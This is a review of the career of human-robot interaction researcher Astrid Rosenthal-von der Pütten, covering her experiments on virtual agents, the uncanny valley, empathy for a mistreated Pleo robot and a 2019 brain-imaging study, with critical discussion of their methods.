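# Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten: her career and research from Duisburg-Essen to RWTH Aachen

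## Studies and doctorate at Duisburg-Essen, to 2014

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten is a professor at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, where she holds the chair for Individual and Technology (iTec, in German *Lehrstuhl für Technik und Individuum*). She studies how people think and feel about robots and virtual characters, and how they act towards them. Her title in the chair's staff directory is Prof. Dr. rer. nat., which marks a doctorate in the natural sciences.

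Her field is human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other. *Astrid Rosenthal von der Pütten* (2025), a short profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, lists the social effects of artificial entities and communication in social media among her interests. She received her doctorate in 2014 from the University of Duisburg-Essen, in a group that worked on both subjects.

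That group was the division "Social Psychology: Media and Communication", which Nicole Krämer leads. In 2010 it belonged to the Faculty of Engineering, in a department that combined computer science with applied cognitive science, so its psychologists shared a department with people who build the systems they study. RC Trust, a research centre that Krämer helped to found, says in its *Portrait of Nicole Krämer* that the team has for many years studied the social psychology of human-technology interaction and of communication through computers. Its subjects range from social media and "fake news" to robots and virtual agents. Rosenthal-von der Pütten was publishing from the division by 2010, at first as Astrid von der Pütten. The double name appears on her papers from 2013.

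### Program or person?

People are often polite to computers. In one experiment by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues, participants rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Virtual characters provoke similar reactions, and around 2010 psychologists still disagreed about why, particularly about whether it mattered who controlled the character. A virtual agent is an on-screen character controlled by a computer program, while an avatar is controlled by a person, though the two can look exactly alike.

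Nass's explanation is called ethopoeia. The human brain developed when only humans spoke, took turns or filled social roles. On this account, such cues still trigger social habits automatically, before people consider what is producing them, so it should make no difference whether they believe they face a program or a person. Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed a rival account, the Threshold Model of Social Influence, in which a character has to cross a threshold before people respond to it socially. A character that people take for a human's avatar crosses it easily, even if its behaviour is unrealistic, while a program has to behave realistically enough to make up for the missing human.

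Von der Pütten and Krämer tested these accounts against each other in *It doesn't matter what you are!* (2010), written with Jonathan Gratch and Sin-Hwa Kang of the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. The German Academic Exchange Service partly funded the study. The team recruited 83 people in the Los Angeles area through Craigslist and paid each of them $20 for an hour. A female character on a large screen asked participants three increasingly intimate questions, the last of which was "What has been the biggest disappointment in your life?"

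All participants interacted with the same system, the Rapport Agent, which Gratch's laboratory had built to behave like an attentive listener. It tracks a speaker's voice and head movements and responds with nods and shifts of posture. Beforehand, the experimenters told half of the participants that the character was a software program and the other half that it copied the movements of another participant in a different room. The character's voice was a recording of a real woman, to make the story about the other participant believable.

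The experimenters also varied how the character behaved. In the condition with high behavioural realism, it breathed, blinked, shifted its posture and nodded while the participant spoke, and an experimenter triggered a slower nod at the end of each answer. In the low condition, it did not nod and stared at the speaker without reacting. Each participant was assigned one of the four combinations of belief and behaviour. If the threshold model is right, the people who believed they were talking to a program and saw it behave lifelessly should differ from the other three groups.

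No such pattern appeared. Belief made a difference on only one measure, as participants who thought they were talking to a program reported more of a group of feelings that included being scared and ashamed. Participants spoke almost twice as much to the nodding character, 226 words on average against 119, and had a stronger sense that they and the character were aware of each other. They also rated it as weaker and more naive, which the authors attributed to its nodding at everything, since this can look submissive. The authors advised designers against "just adding" human-like behaviour to a character, because each new behaviour can have side effects.

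Neither participants' beliefs nor the nodding changed how much they revealed about themselves. This result matters for the threshold model because people tend to disclose more when they feel anonymous, and participants facing an unresponsive program had good reason to feel that way.

Von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that ethopoeia explains the results better, provided one adds Nass's earlier suggestion that the more human characteristics a system shows, the stronger the social reaction. They acknowledged that ethopoeia in its plain form predicts no difference, and that failing to find a difference cannot prove that none exists. With about 20 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of belief. The researchers also tested about 20 outcomes, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold chance alone would produce about one significant result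 for each factor. The single effect of belief may therefore be noise, and so may one of the three effects of nodding. The most secure effect is the difference in the number of words (p = .008), which also has the advantage of being observed behaviour rather than self-report.

Critics could also object that nodding is not realistic enough for a program to cross the threshold. Von der Pütten and her co-authors answered that, if so, believing the partner was human should have made a large difference by itself, and it did not. *Who's there?*, a conference paper by von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch, appears to describe the same experiment, with the same design and number of participants. It concentrates on social presence, the feeling of being with somebody.

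In the 2010 experiment, even the staring character had a face, a body and a voice, so all four groups received plenty of social cues. To address this limitation, Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues replaced the unresponsive character with plain text in *Does Humanity Matter?* (2012). The 90 participants again came from Los Angeles and answered the same three questions aloud. Half of them met the Rapport Agent, and half read the questions in a window on the screen. Within each half, some believed that a person was asking the questions and others that a program was. To make a human chat partner believable, the team imitated a messenger program, with a delay of 15 to 30 seconds and a notice that the other participant was typing.

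The results largely agree with those of 2010. Participants felt a stronger sense of mutual awareness with the character than with the text window, paid it more attention and described it less negatively. Their belief about who was asking the questions again affected only the feeling of social presence, which was higher among those who thought it was a person (4.2 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale). Appel and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire's wording caused this difference. Its items refer to whether "the person" seems conscious and alive, and people who have just been told that a real person is next door will tend to agree.

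That explanation is plausible, but the effect was not small. Belief accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in social presence left after allowing for the other factor. The character accounted for 15 per cent in mutual awareness, but only 5 and 7.5 per cent in the other two measures it affected. The comparison also unfairly favoured the character, because written questions stayed on the screen and spoken ones did not, so participants had to attend more closely to the character for reasons unrelated to how human it seemed. This time the character did not get people to talk more. Together the two experiments give good grounds for doubting the threshold model, and somewhat weaker grounds for thinking belief unimportant.

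Appel and colleagues recommended that later studies use bodily measures as well as questionnaires. The group soon used two such measures. Skin conductance measures bodily arousal through small changes in sweating, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain as an indirect sign of neural activity. The group's experiments on empathy with robots date from 2013 and 2014, and her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Astrid M. Rosenthal-von der Pütten*, lists an fMRI study among them.

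### An android in a café

Alongside her work on virtual characters, von der Pütten began studying androids, robots designed to look as human as possible. Androids raise a problem that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970 as the uncanny valley. Mori hypothesized that people like a robot more the more human it looks, up to a point just short of full likeness, where liking drops sharply. The valley is the dip between this point and the point where nobody can tell the robot from a person and liking has risen again.

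Few researchers had been able to watch what people do when they come across an android in everyday life, since most androids are hard to take out of the laboratory. They got an opportunity in September 2009, when the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria, hosted Geminoid HI-1, a robotic copy of its creator, Hiroshi Ishiguro, a professor at the University of Osaka. *Featured Artist*, the festival's page on Ishiguro, defines a geminoid as a robot "created as a clone of an actual human being" and traces the name to the Latin *geminus*, twin. Sensors and a network link let the person control the robot from elsewhere. According to Ars Electronica's *Geminoid Research Collaboration* (2009), the android appeared in the exhibition and also sat as a "guest" in the museum's Café Cubus, where the researchers wanted to see how people would react.

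In the café, Geminoid sat behind a table with information material about Japan beside it. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025), a later study of museum visitors' opinions of androids, reports that Geminoid either passively watched a laptop, automatically looked up at people who walked past, or was controlled remotely by a human operator. The researchers combined structured interviews with an analysis of video recordings. Their first report, the 2011 paper *An android in the field*, cites ELAN, a program for marking when each behaviour in a recording begins and ends. They probably used it to code what passers-by did.

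Almost half of the people took Geminoid for a human. Those who recognised it as a robot showed more interest than negative emotion, and they tried out what it could do. The full journal article, *The Uncanny in the Wild* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2014), followed three years later, with Ishiguro among its six authors.

The first of these findings is easy to overrate, because café guests have little reason to study a man sitting quietly at a table, and some of those who took the robot for human may hardly have looked at it. *Conversations with Andrea* reports that the more eye contact the robot made, the more easily people detected that it was a robot. In the Los Angeles experiments, by contrast, human-like behaviour strengthened social reactions. Participants there could see that they faced an animated figure, so nodding could only make it seem more human. Geminoid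 already looked human, and every movement gave people another chance to notice that something was wrong.

People who realized the android was a robot are more informative for testing Mori's hypothesis, because those who didn't notice could not have disliked it for being a near-human machine. The curiosity of those who did notice counts against the idea that an android this lifelike must repel people.

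Visitors' reactions were less comfortable in a separate set of interviews from the same festival. In *Exploring the Uncanny Valley with Geminoid HI-1 in a Real-World Application*, Becker-Asano, Ogawa and colleagues (2010) analysed 24 interviews with visitors who had spoken to the android while Christian Becker-Asano operated it. Nine visitors (37.5 per cent) mentioned an uncanny feeling, seven (29 per cent) enjoyed talking to the android, and five said their feelings changed during the encounter.

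Becker-Asano and colleagues write that "only" 37.5 per cent felt something uncanny. That is still a considerable share, although the group was so small that each visitor accounts for about four percentage points. Part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what people were doing. A guest who glances at a figure in a café, or walks up to inspect it, can leave at any moment, while a visitor in conversation looks at the face at close range and waits for an answer. Interviews can also bring out feelings that a camera would not record. The two studies agree about which features showed that the figure was a robot. Becker-Asano and colleagues named its body movements, its facial expression and its ability to direct its gaze as the things to improve. The studies were not fully independent, since Becker-Asano, Kohei Ogawa, Shuichi Nishio and Ishiguro, who wrote the interview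 paper, also co-wrote the 2014 article on the café.

Five visitors changed their minds during their conversations, although the robot's appearance stayed the same. Mori's graph does not easily explain this, because it gives each degree of human likeness only one level of liking.

### The dissertation and the shape of the valley

Rosenthal-von der Pütten wrote her doctoral thesis on the uncanny valley. *Uncannily human: experimental investigation of the uncanny valley phenomenon* (2014) is in English and runs to 356 pages. Two journal articles on the subject came out that year, the report on the café in Linz and a survey of robot design. The survey shows most clearly what she thought was wrong with the hypothesis and how she proposed to test it.

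Mori's graph of liking against human likeness was an illustration, not a plot of measurements. It also leaves open which features make a robot look human or unpleasant. In *How design characteristics of robots determine evaluation and uncanny valley related responses*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer (2014) began from what they called the conceptual shortcomings of the uncanny valley hypothesis. In an online survey, 151 people rated standardised pictures of 40 robots. A cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar items, divided the robots into six groups. The groups had distinct designs and differed significantly on six dimensions of judgement, including how threatening, familiar and likeable the robots seemed.

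One result concerns the horizontal axis of Mori's graph. Respondents rated the robots in two of the six groups low on both "mechanical" and "human-like", so a robot can evidently look like neither a person nor a machine. The paper recommends that future researchers ask about the two qualities separately instead of treating them as opposite ends of one scale. In studies that used a single scale, a robot rated in the middle may be half human-like and half mechanical, or it may be neither.

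Respondents found three of the groups threatening, two made up of androids and one of humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape but are plainly machines. They rated the androids as more likeable and more familiar than the humanoids, whereas Mori's reasoning about the uncanny valley implies that the androids should have been less likeable because they are closer to human. Almost all the robots in the groups with high threat ratings walked on two legs, which suggests that threat also depends on something Mori's graph does not include. If respondents can find two robots threatening and still like one more than the other, a single line for "liking" cannot represent their reaction.

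The authors also tested the shape of the curve directly. If *L* stands for liking and *H* for human likeness, a cubic function has the form

*L* = *a* + *bH* + *cH*² + *dH*³

where the data determine the four numbers *a* to *d*. A curve of this kind can change direction twice, so it can rise to a peak, fall into a valley and rise again, as Mori's does. Without the last term the function is quadratic and can change direction only once. It can have a peak or a valley, but not one after the other. Without the last two terms it is a straight line. The cubic is therefore the simplest function of this family that can reproduce Mori's drawing, and if the drawing is right it ought to describe the ratings better than the simpler functions do.

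Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer found that linear or quadratic relationships accounted for the ratings better than a cubic one. A cubic function can always fit the data points at least as closely as a quadratic one, because setting *d* to zero makes it quadratic. The comparison therefore depends on whether the additional term improves the fit enough to justify including it. If it does not, the data contain no sign of the second change of direction needed for a valley with a slope on either side.

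This is good evidence against the graph as a general law of robot design, but it does not rule out a valley. Mori placed the drop in a narrow stretch close to full human likeness, and a smooth curve fitted to 40 robots can miss it if only a few of them fall in that stretch. Pictures also leave out movement, which Mori expected to deepen the valley. In Linz, movement had revealed that Geminoid was a robot. Other researchers have found a dip using different sets of robots and different measures of liking. Rosenthal-von der Pütten herself returned to the question in papers of 2015 and 2019.

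## Experiments on empathy with mistreated robots, 2013 to 2014

Rosenthal-von der Pütten became known outside her field through two studies of how people react to violence against a robot. Both used films of Pleo, a toy dinosaur about the size of a small dog. In some films a person stroked it, and in others a person hit and strangled it.

The studies measured viewers' reactions. They provide no evidence that a robot feels anything, and the researchers were not looking for any. Pleo had sensors, motors and speakers, and its cries were sounds its makers had designed.

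### The Pleo experiment

The work goes back at least to 2010, when Krämer, von der Pütten, Laura Hoffmann, Sabrina Sobieraj and Sabrina Eimler wrote an unpublished German manuscript, *Empathische Reaktionen gegenüber einem Roboter* ("Empathic reactions to a robot"). The same five people wrote *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, which appeared online in November 2012 and in print in 2013. The European Union funded the research.

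Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues started from the Media Equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's thesis that people treat computers and other media much as they treat real people. There were also anecdotes about owners growing attached to their robots. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* describes a long-term study in which two of six elderly participants seemed to form such a bond, giving the robot a name and talking to it.

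Forty people each watched two short videos, so the researchers could compare each person's reactions to both. In the friendly one, a hand caressed Pleo's neck and body while the robot purred and wagged its tail. In the other, according to The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?* (2013), the same hand wrapped the robot's head in plastic, battered its body and strangled it with a noose. Pleo flailed its limbs and made crying and choking noises, as Bushwick describes them in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. Some participants had first spent ten minutes with a Pleo, while the others had never seen one.

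Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues measured participants' arousal through skin conductance during the videos and asked them afterwards how they felt and what they thought of the robot. Arousal was higher during the violent video. After it, participants reported more negative and fewer positive feelings and expressed concern for the robot. Ten minutes of earlier contact with the robot had no effect.

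Skin conductance rises with almost any strong reaction, including shock, disgust and amusement. The violent video also had more thrashing and distressed noises than the friendly one, which might arouse even viewers who feel no pity. The questionnaires are therefore essential, because they show that the arousal came with unpleasant feelings and concern for Pleo. However, people who have just watched a hand strangle a robot dinosaur can guess that concern is the more socially acceptable answer. The agreement between the two measures is more convincing than either alone, because people can't easily fake their skin conductance.

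The finding about earlier contact is harder to interpret. Ten minutes is very little time to become attached to anything, and a comparison between two groups drawn from 40 people could detect only a fairly large difference.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten told The Verge that earlier researchers "didn't really ask people how they were feeling" or use objective measures. The first claim is overstated, because in 2009 Laurel Riek and colleagues had shown people 30-second clips of humans shouting at and pushing various robots, and had asked how sorry they felt for each one. People felt more for the robots that looked more human, according to a summary of that study in *Feeling with a robot*, a paper on a later experiment from the Technical University of Berlin. The Duisburg-Essen experiment was more distinctive in measuring bodily arousal alongside people's answers.

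### A woman, a robot and a box

The first experiment had no comparison with a human victim. For the second, Frank Schulte, Stefan Maderwald and Matthias Brand joined the original five researchers, and the team switched to fMRI. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues first reported on it in the two-page *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (2013), presented at a conference in Tokyo in March 2013, according to the RWTH Aachen publication record. The full article, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI*, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2014, with Krämer as the last of eight authors.

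Fourteen people lay in the scanner and watched videos of a woman, a Pleo robot and a lifeless box, each treated both affectionately and violently. The woman's T-shirt and the box were green like the robot, presumably so that colour could not explain any difference. Binus University's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* lists tickles, hugs, caresses and massages among the affectionate acts. In the violent videos, the attacker shook or dropped the victim or put a plastic bag over its head. Participants also filled in questionnaires.

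When the treatment was affectionate, the scans showed similar activity for the woman and the robot, including in limbic structures, which are regions deep in the brain involved in emotion.

Violence also produced similar patterns in limbic structures for both victims, but here the researchers found a difference. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, summarise it as greater activity in the right putamen when participants saw violence against the woman than against the robot. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues took this to suggest that people feel more concern for a human in a bad situation than for a robot. In the questionnaires, participants also reported some empathy for the robot and more for the woman.

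According to The Verge, brain activity did not differ significantly between the experimental videos and the control videos, which used a box. Taken literally, this means the scans showed no significant difference between watching an attack on a dinosaur or a woman and watching an attack on a box. Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the films. One participant said she felt sympathy during the violent box video because the attacker seemed to hurt her own hand. For future studies, Rosenthal-von der Pütten planned to replace the attacker with a disembodied hammer.

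Her explanation is reasonable, but it also raises a problem for the other videos. If viewers reacted to the pain of the hand that hit the box, they may have done the same for the hand that hit Pleo. Or they may have reacted to the brutality itself, whatever the target. Empathy with both the woman and the robot would produce similar activity for the two, but so would either of these other explanations. The control object was meant to distinguish between them but did not do so in this study.

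Limbic structures respond in many emotional states, so activity there shows at most that a video affected the viewer, not that the viewer felt for the victim. The putamen is even less specific, since it is best known for helping to control movement. Inferring a particular feeling from an active region, which psychologists call reverse inference, is reliable only to the extent that the region responds to that feeling alone. The interpretation as empathy in the 2013 and 2014 reports therefore depends heavily on participants' questionnaire answers.

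Fourteen participants is also a small sample for claiming that two responses are alike, because a real difference between responses to the woman and the robot could easily fail to reach significance. The difference under violence is in one respect more reliable, because the team found it despite the small sample and the questionnaire results are consistent with it, but its size is uncertain. Smithsonian Magazine wrote that limbic activity was "much greater" for the mistreated human, which is stronger than the conference abstract's wording.

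*Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) cites the study in its introduction as finding a difference between violence against humans and violence against robots, but in its discussion as finding no difference.

### "Humans feel empathy for robots"

That was the headline of a press release in April 2013, two months before the group presented both studies at the International Communication Association's conference in London. The headline matches what participants said about themselves, but it omits that they felt more for the woman. Readers who learn that the research involved brain scans may also assume that the scans proved the empathy.

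Gizmodo went further, reporting an "overwhelmingly strong reaction to the scenes of violence". In a short podcast for *Scientific American*, Bushwick did mention that abuse of the human caused more concern than abuse of the robot. The Verge reported the awkward result about the box and Rosenthal-von der Pütten's account of what had gone wrong.

In the press release, Rosenthal-von der Pütten said that robot companions could help elderly people live at home for longer, support disabled people and keep patients working at their rehabilitation. But she said the excitement of new technology wears off, especially with boring and repetitive exercises. Robotics researchers hope to solve this by giving robots humanlike abilities such as emotion and empathy.

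This is a sensible motive for research on companion robots, but the two studies do not test it. *Feeling with a robot* distinguishes research on robots that simulate empathy from research on people's empathy with robots. The press statement is mostly about simulated empathy, while the experiments examined what people feel. Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session, so they cannot show whether concern for a robot lasts after the novelty wears off.

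Alexander Reben, a roboticist outside the group, told LiveScience that the result was unsurprising because Pleo looked and behaved like an animal. Reben builds small cardboard robots that exploit people's fondness for cute creatures. His explanation suggests that participants responded more to Pleo's big eyes, whimpering and wagging tail than to its being a robot. A stuffed toy with a loudspeaker might have had the same effect, but neither experiment tested this. Rosenthal-von der Pütten had chosen Pleo partly for its lifelike sounds and partly because it was fairly cheap.

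She told The Verge that she wanted to study verbal abuse of a robot next, and a later study at her Aachen chair was about bullied delivery robots. She had no doubt that "the robots will come."

### Later tests

Emily Cross's group ran the most direct test of whether familiarity matters. They scanned 26 students at Bangor University in Wales before and after the students took home Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a face on a small screen. The students were to play with it for at least half an hour a day over five days. They averaged 192 minutes in total, about nineteen times the contact in the Pleo experiment.

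In the scanner, participants watched ten-second videos in which an actress or a Cozmo robot seemed to receive painful or pleasant electric shocks through wires. The videos showed no attacker's hand striking anyone, which avoids the difficulty with the green box. The analysis relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it processes the same thing twice in a row. If the same mechanism handles human pain and robot pain, a video of the robot in pain should produce a weaker response when it follows a video of the woman in pain. Cross and colleagues preregistered the prediction that this effect would grow after participants spent five days with the robot.

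It did not grow, and the students did not come to feel closer to the robot or rate its pain and pleasure as more intense. Both before and after, they rated the robot's expressions as weaker than the actress's, with medians of 2.6 and 3.9 out of 5. Excluding the six students who had played for less than two hours did not change the brain results. The experiment involved much more contact and had a better design than the 2013 work, and it supports the earlier finding that brief contact has little effect. However, it did not test the effect of living with a robot for months or years, and its sample of 26 people was not large.

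Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, can show when a reaction occurs. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) showed 15 adults pictures of human and robot hands in painful and harmless situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of one brain wave was larger for painful pictures of both human and robot hands. The earlier part increased only for human hands, but the difference in this effect between human and robot hands narrowly missed statistical significance. A partly shared response that is weaker for robots would fit the pattern that the Duisburg-Essen group reported, although the sample was just as small.

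Chin and colleagues showed 39 students in Denver photographs of ten human and ten robot faces. In half of the conditions, the researchers had edited in a needle piercing the face. They measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, by shining near-infrared light through the skull. Activity there did not differ significantly between human and robot faces.

This is weak evidence that the brain treats the two alike, because activity did not differ between pierced and untouched faces either, even when the faces were human. The students' ratings are more informative. They attributed more pain to human faces than to robot faces even without a needle, and the needle raised both ratings by practically the same amount.

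Chin and colleagues looked only at the prefrontal cortex, so their null result does not contradict differences found elsewhere in the brain. They cite *Do we empathize humanoid robots and humans in the same way?* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) for distinct activity in the temporoparietal junction in response to a humanoid robot's pain. This region towards the back of the brain helps people work out what others are thinking.

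In *Feeling with a robot* (2023), a Berlin group doubted that violence was the right test of empathy, since few people will ever see someone strangle a robot. The Pleo experiment inspired their use of filmed robot movements, but they replaced the abuse with a shared task. In an online experiment, 180 people solved a puzzle by following filmed instructions from either Pepper, a robot with a head and arms, or Panda, an industrial robot arm. Some read a description that gave the robot a name and a life story, and others read a technical one. Afterwards, participants could write in a guestbook for the robot, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or leave.

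Of the 180 participants, 111 did something for the robot. Neither its looks nor its description had a significant effect on this choice or on the overall empathy score. People's general tendency to attribute human qualities to machines predicted that score better, although it explained only about a tenth of the variation. In an unplanned analysis, Pepper scored higher than Panda on the questions about sharing the robot's feelings. The results qualify Reben's objection. An animal-like design may strengthen people's reactions, but many people will make a small gesture even for an industrial arm. Some may have signed the petition because they liked the idea of a better sensor, so signing it is not clear proof of empathy.

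Two recent projects, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), returned to videos of abuse. Both used internet clips, about 35 seconds long, of people mistreating a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid. The 2025 project tracked viewers' faces and eye movements through their webcams, and the 2026 project had 201 participants. Each person saw only one robot. The attackers broke the spider-like robot's legs but kicked or shoved the others, so different responses to the robots could also reflect the different kinds of violence. Neither project included a human victim or a lifeless object.

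Together, these experiments make it more credible that people respond to a robot's apparent pain, though usually less strongly than to a human's. None of them replicates the 2014 study, because none scanned viewers' brains as they watched a person, a robot and an object receive the same treatment. They also do not show how much of the brain response in the 2014 study was empathy.

Most of this work used video, which is a limitation. In a 2015 experiment by Stela Seo and colleagues, a robot told people that it was afraid of losing its memory, and a researcher then reset it. People felt more empathy for a physical robot than for a simulated one. This suggests that viewers might have felt more for a Pleo in the same room, although a video of a real robot is different from a simulation.

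Feeling sorry for a robot does not necessarily stop people from hurting it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018) describes an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. An experimenter told participants to punish the robot's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

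## Postdoctoral work and the appointment at RWTH Aachen, 2014 to 2019

After her doctorate, Rosenthal-von der Pütten kept publishing with Krämer and took up new subjects alongside her work on the uncanny valley. CSAuthors, a database of computer science authors, includes papers from 2015 to 2018 on elderly people learning to train a robot companion, robots and virtual agents as partners for language learners, and a questionnaire about how people perceive the bodies of artificial agents.

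By July 2019 she was a professor at RWTH Aachen and held the chair for Individual and Technology, according to the University of Cambridge press release *Scientists identify possible source of the uncanny valley in the brain*. She may have started a year or more earlier. The RWTH Aachen library created its record for the chair on 13 June 2018, so the chair probably existed by then, but a library can open such a record before a new professor arrives.

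The chair's task is to understand how people think, feel and behave when they interact with intelligent systems, according to the subtitle of a chapter about the chair in the university's publication list. RWTH Aachen's directory places the chair in the department *Mensch, Technologie und Gesellschaft* (people, technology and society). GESDA gives the department's English name as Technology, Innovation, and Society, and lists her as a full professor.

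### Does the valley affect everyone?

In 2015 Rosenthal-von der Pütten co-wrote two papers that bear on whether everybody reacts to robots in the same way, as Mori's single curve suggests. For one of them, she and Krämer interviewed people about pictures and videos of humanoid robots and androids that might seem uncanny. Participants reported both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. They inferred certain abilities from certain features and saw little value in a human appearance that served no function. They also judged the androids' looks by the standards of human attractiveness.

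The interviews explored two explanations of the uncanny valley, that androids disturb people who cannot decide whether to class them as humans or machines, and that androids stir a subconscious fear of being replaced. Participants seemed unsure how to class the androids, and some, but not all, felt uncomfortable at the thought of robots replacing them. However, interviews are a poor test of the second explanation because people cannot report a fear they are unaware of.

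The other paper, "The uncanny valley phenomenon: Does it affect all of us?", is a commentary she wrote with Astrid Weiss. *Interaction Studies* published it in 2015 (volume 16, issue 2) as one of seven responses to an article by Karl MacDorman and Steven Entezari of Indiana University, who had collected the data. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Weiss cited earlier work on how personality influences the distance people keep from a robot, and on implicit measures, which researchers use to infer attitudes without asking about them directly.

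In *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) used questionnaires to measure nine traits, including neuroticism, perfectionism and religious fundamentalism. At least 489 people also watched videos of androids and rated how eerie and warm the androids seemed. MacDorman and Entezari counted people as more sensitive to the uncanny valley if they rated the androids eerier and less warm.

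Four of the measures predicted both ratings: neuroticism, anxiety (a component of neuroticism), religious fundamentalism and "animal reminder sensitivity". People with high animal reminder sensitivity are easily disturbed by reminders that the body is vulnerable and mortal, such as a corpse or a severed hand. Perfectionists' concern over mistakes and a tendency to become distressed when others are in trouble predicted eeriness but not warmth. In the statistical model, animal reminder sensitivity raised eeriness directly, while religious fundamentalism affected it through people's attitudes to robots, such as the conviction that humans are unique.

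These correlations cannot show that a trait causes the reaction. Someone who finds all robots eerie will also give androids high eeriness ratings, so the measure will count that person as sensitive to the valley even though they don't have one. To find a valley in an individual, researchers need that person's ratings of many figures, from the plainly mechanical to the human. Tyler Burleigh called for attention to individual response patterns in another of the seven commentaries, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten's next study of the valley took this approach.

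### The 2019 brain study

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms for Accepting and Rejecting Artificial Social Partners*, looked for brain activity that follows the shape of Mori's curve. Stefan Maderwald and Matthias Brand, who had worked on the fMRI study of empathy, joined them again, and the fifth author was Fabian Grabenhorst, a neuroscientist at Cambridge. The foundation that had funded her doctoral fellowship appears to have helped fund the study, so the experiment may have begun well before she moved to Aachen.

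The team recruited 26 people aged 18 to 35, most of them students, and analysed data from 21. Lost data and technical problems accounted for four of the five exclusions. In the scanner, participants saw six pictures from each of six classes:

- mechanoid robots, whose designers did not try to make them look human
- humanoid robots, with a roughly human body but no clear facial features
- androids
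- "artificial humans"
- people with physical impairments
- people without physical impairments

The artificial humans were composite photographs of people, not robots. The team combined portraits of people who had undergone extreme plastic surgery with photographs of volunteers' bodies, and reduced the colour until the skin looked light grey. The heads and bodies did not quite match. The team wanted figures that lacked an android's stiff posture and visible machinery and looked more human than an android, but still looked wrong.

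Participants rated each picture from 1 to 5 for likability, familiarity and human likeness. For each person, the researchers then drew a straight line through the ratings of the five other classes, predicting likability from human likeness, and checked how far the artificial humans fell below it. If *H* is a participant's rating of their human likeness and *L* the rating of their likability, the depth of that participant's valley is

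*D* = (*a* + *bH*) − *L*

where *a* and *b* describe the person's own line. A positive *D* means that the person liked the artificial humans less than their human likeness would predict. It was significantly above zero in 18 of the 21 participants, though its size varied considerably. This measure avoids the weakness in MacDorman and Entezari's, because someone who dislikes every robot simply has a different line.

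In the second task, participants chose whom they would rather receive a gift from. The researchers told them that every person and robot in the pictures had already picked one of four presents: a cinema voucher, a bottle of sparkling wine, dishwasher tablets or toilet deodoriser blocks. Each of the 108 trials showed two of them, and participants picked one without knowing which present it had chosen. Every participant received the cinema voucher, whatever their choices.

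Participants usually preferred gifts from humans. They were more likely to choose a figure they had rated as more likable, familiar and human-like, and a model based on these three ratings correctly classified about 86 per cent of choices. The gap between humans and artificial humans was again larger than human likeness alone would predict. The finding therefore extends from stated liking to a decision, although very little was at stake.

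### How two signals could make a valley

The scans suggested that brain regions responded differently to human likeness. Activity in the temporoparietal junction rose steadily with human likeness. The fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, helps people recognise faces and objects. Its activity fell as robots and artificial humans became more human-like, but its response to real humans was about average. The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes, responded much more strongly to humans than to anything else, so it may distinguish humans from non-humans.

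The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies below it and helps people judge how much they value things. According to the University of Cambridge, members of the team had earlier found that it responds to the reward value of milkshakes and pleasant touch. In this study, its activity broadly increased with human likeness but was lower than expected for the artificial humans, a pattern that matches the uncanny valley.

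Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues proposed that the brain could produce this dip by multiplying the first two signals. Suppose that human likeness, *h*, runs from 0 to 1 and that the signal in the temporoparietal junction equals *h*. Suppose also that the signal in the fusiform gyrus equals 1 − *h* for everything that is not human and 0.5 for real humans. The following numbers are invented to show how the model works.

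| Figure | Human likeness (*h*) | Temporoparietal junction | Fusiform gyrus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanoid robot | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Android | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Artificial human | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Human | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The product rises, levels off, drops for the artificial human and then jumps for the real one. The drop comes from *h*(1 − *h*), which shrinks towards zero as a non-human figure approaches full human likeness, and the recovery comes from the different rule for humans, so neither signal needs a valley of its own. The authors suggested that the signal from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is not part of the multiplication, could indicate to the brain which rule applies. Multiplying the signals is biologically plausible because sensory systems often combine signals this way.

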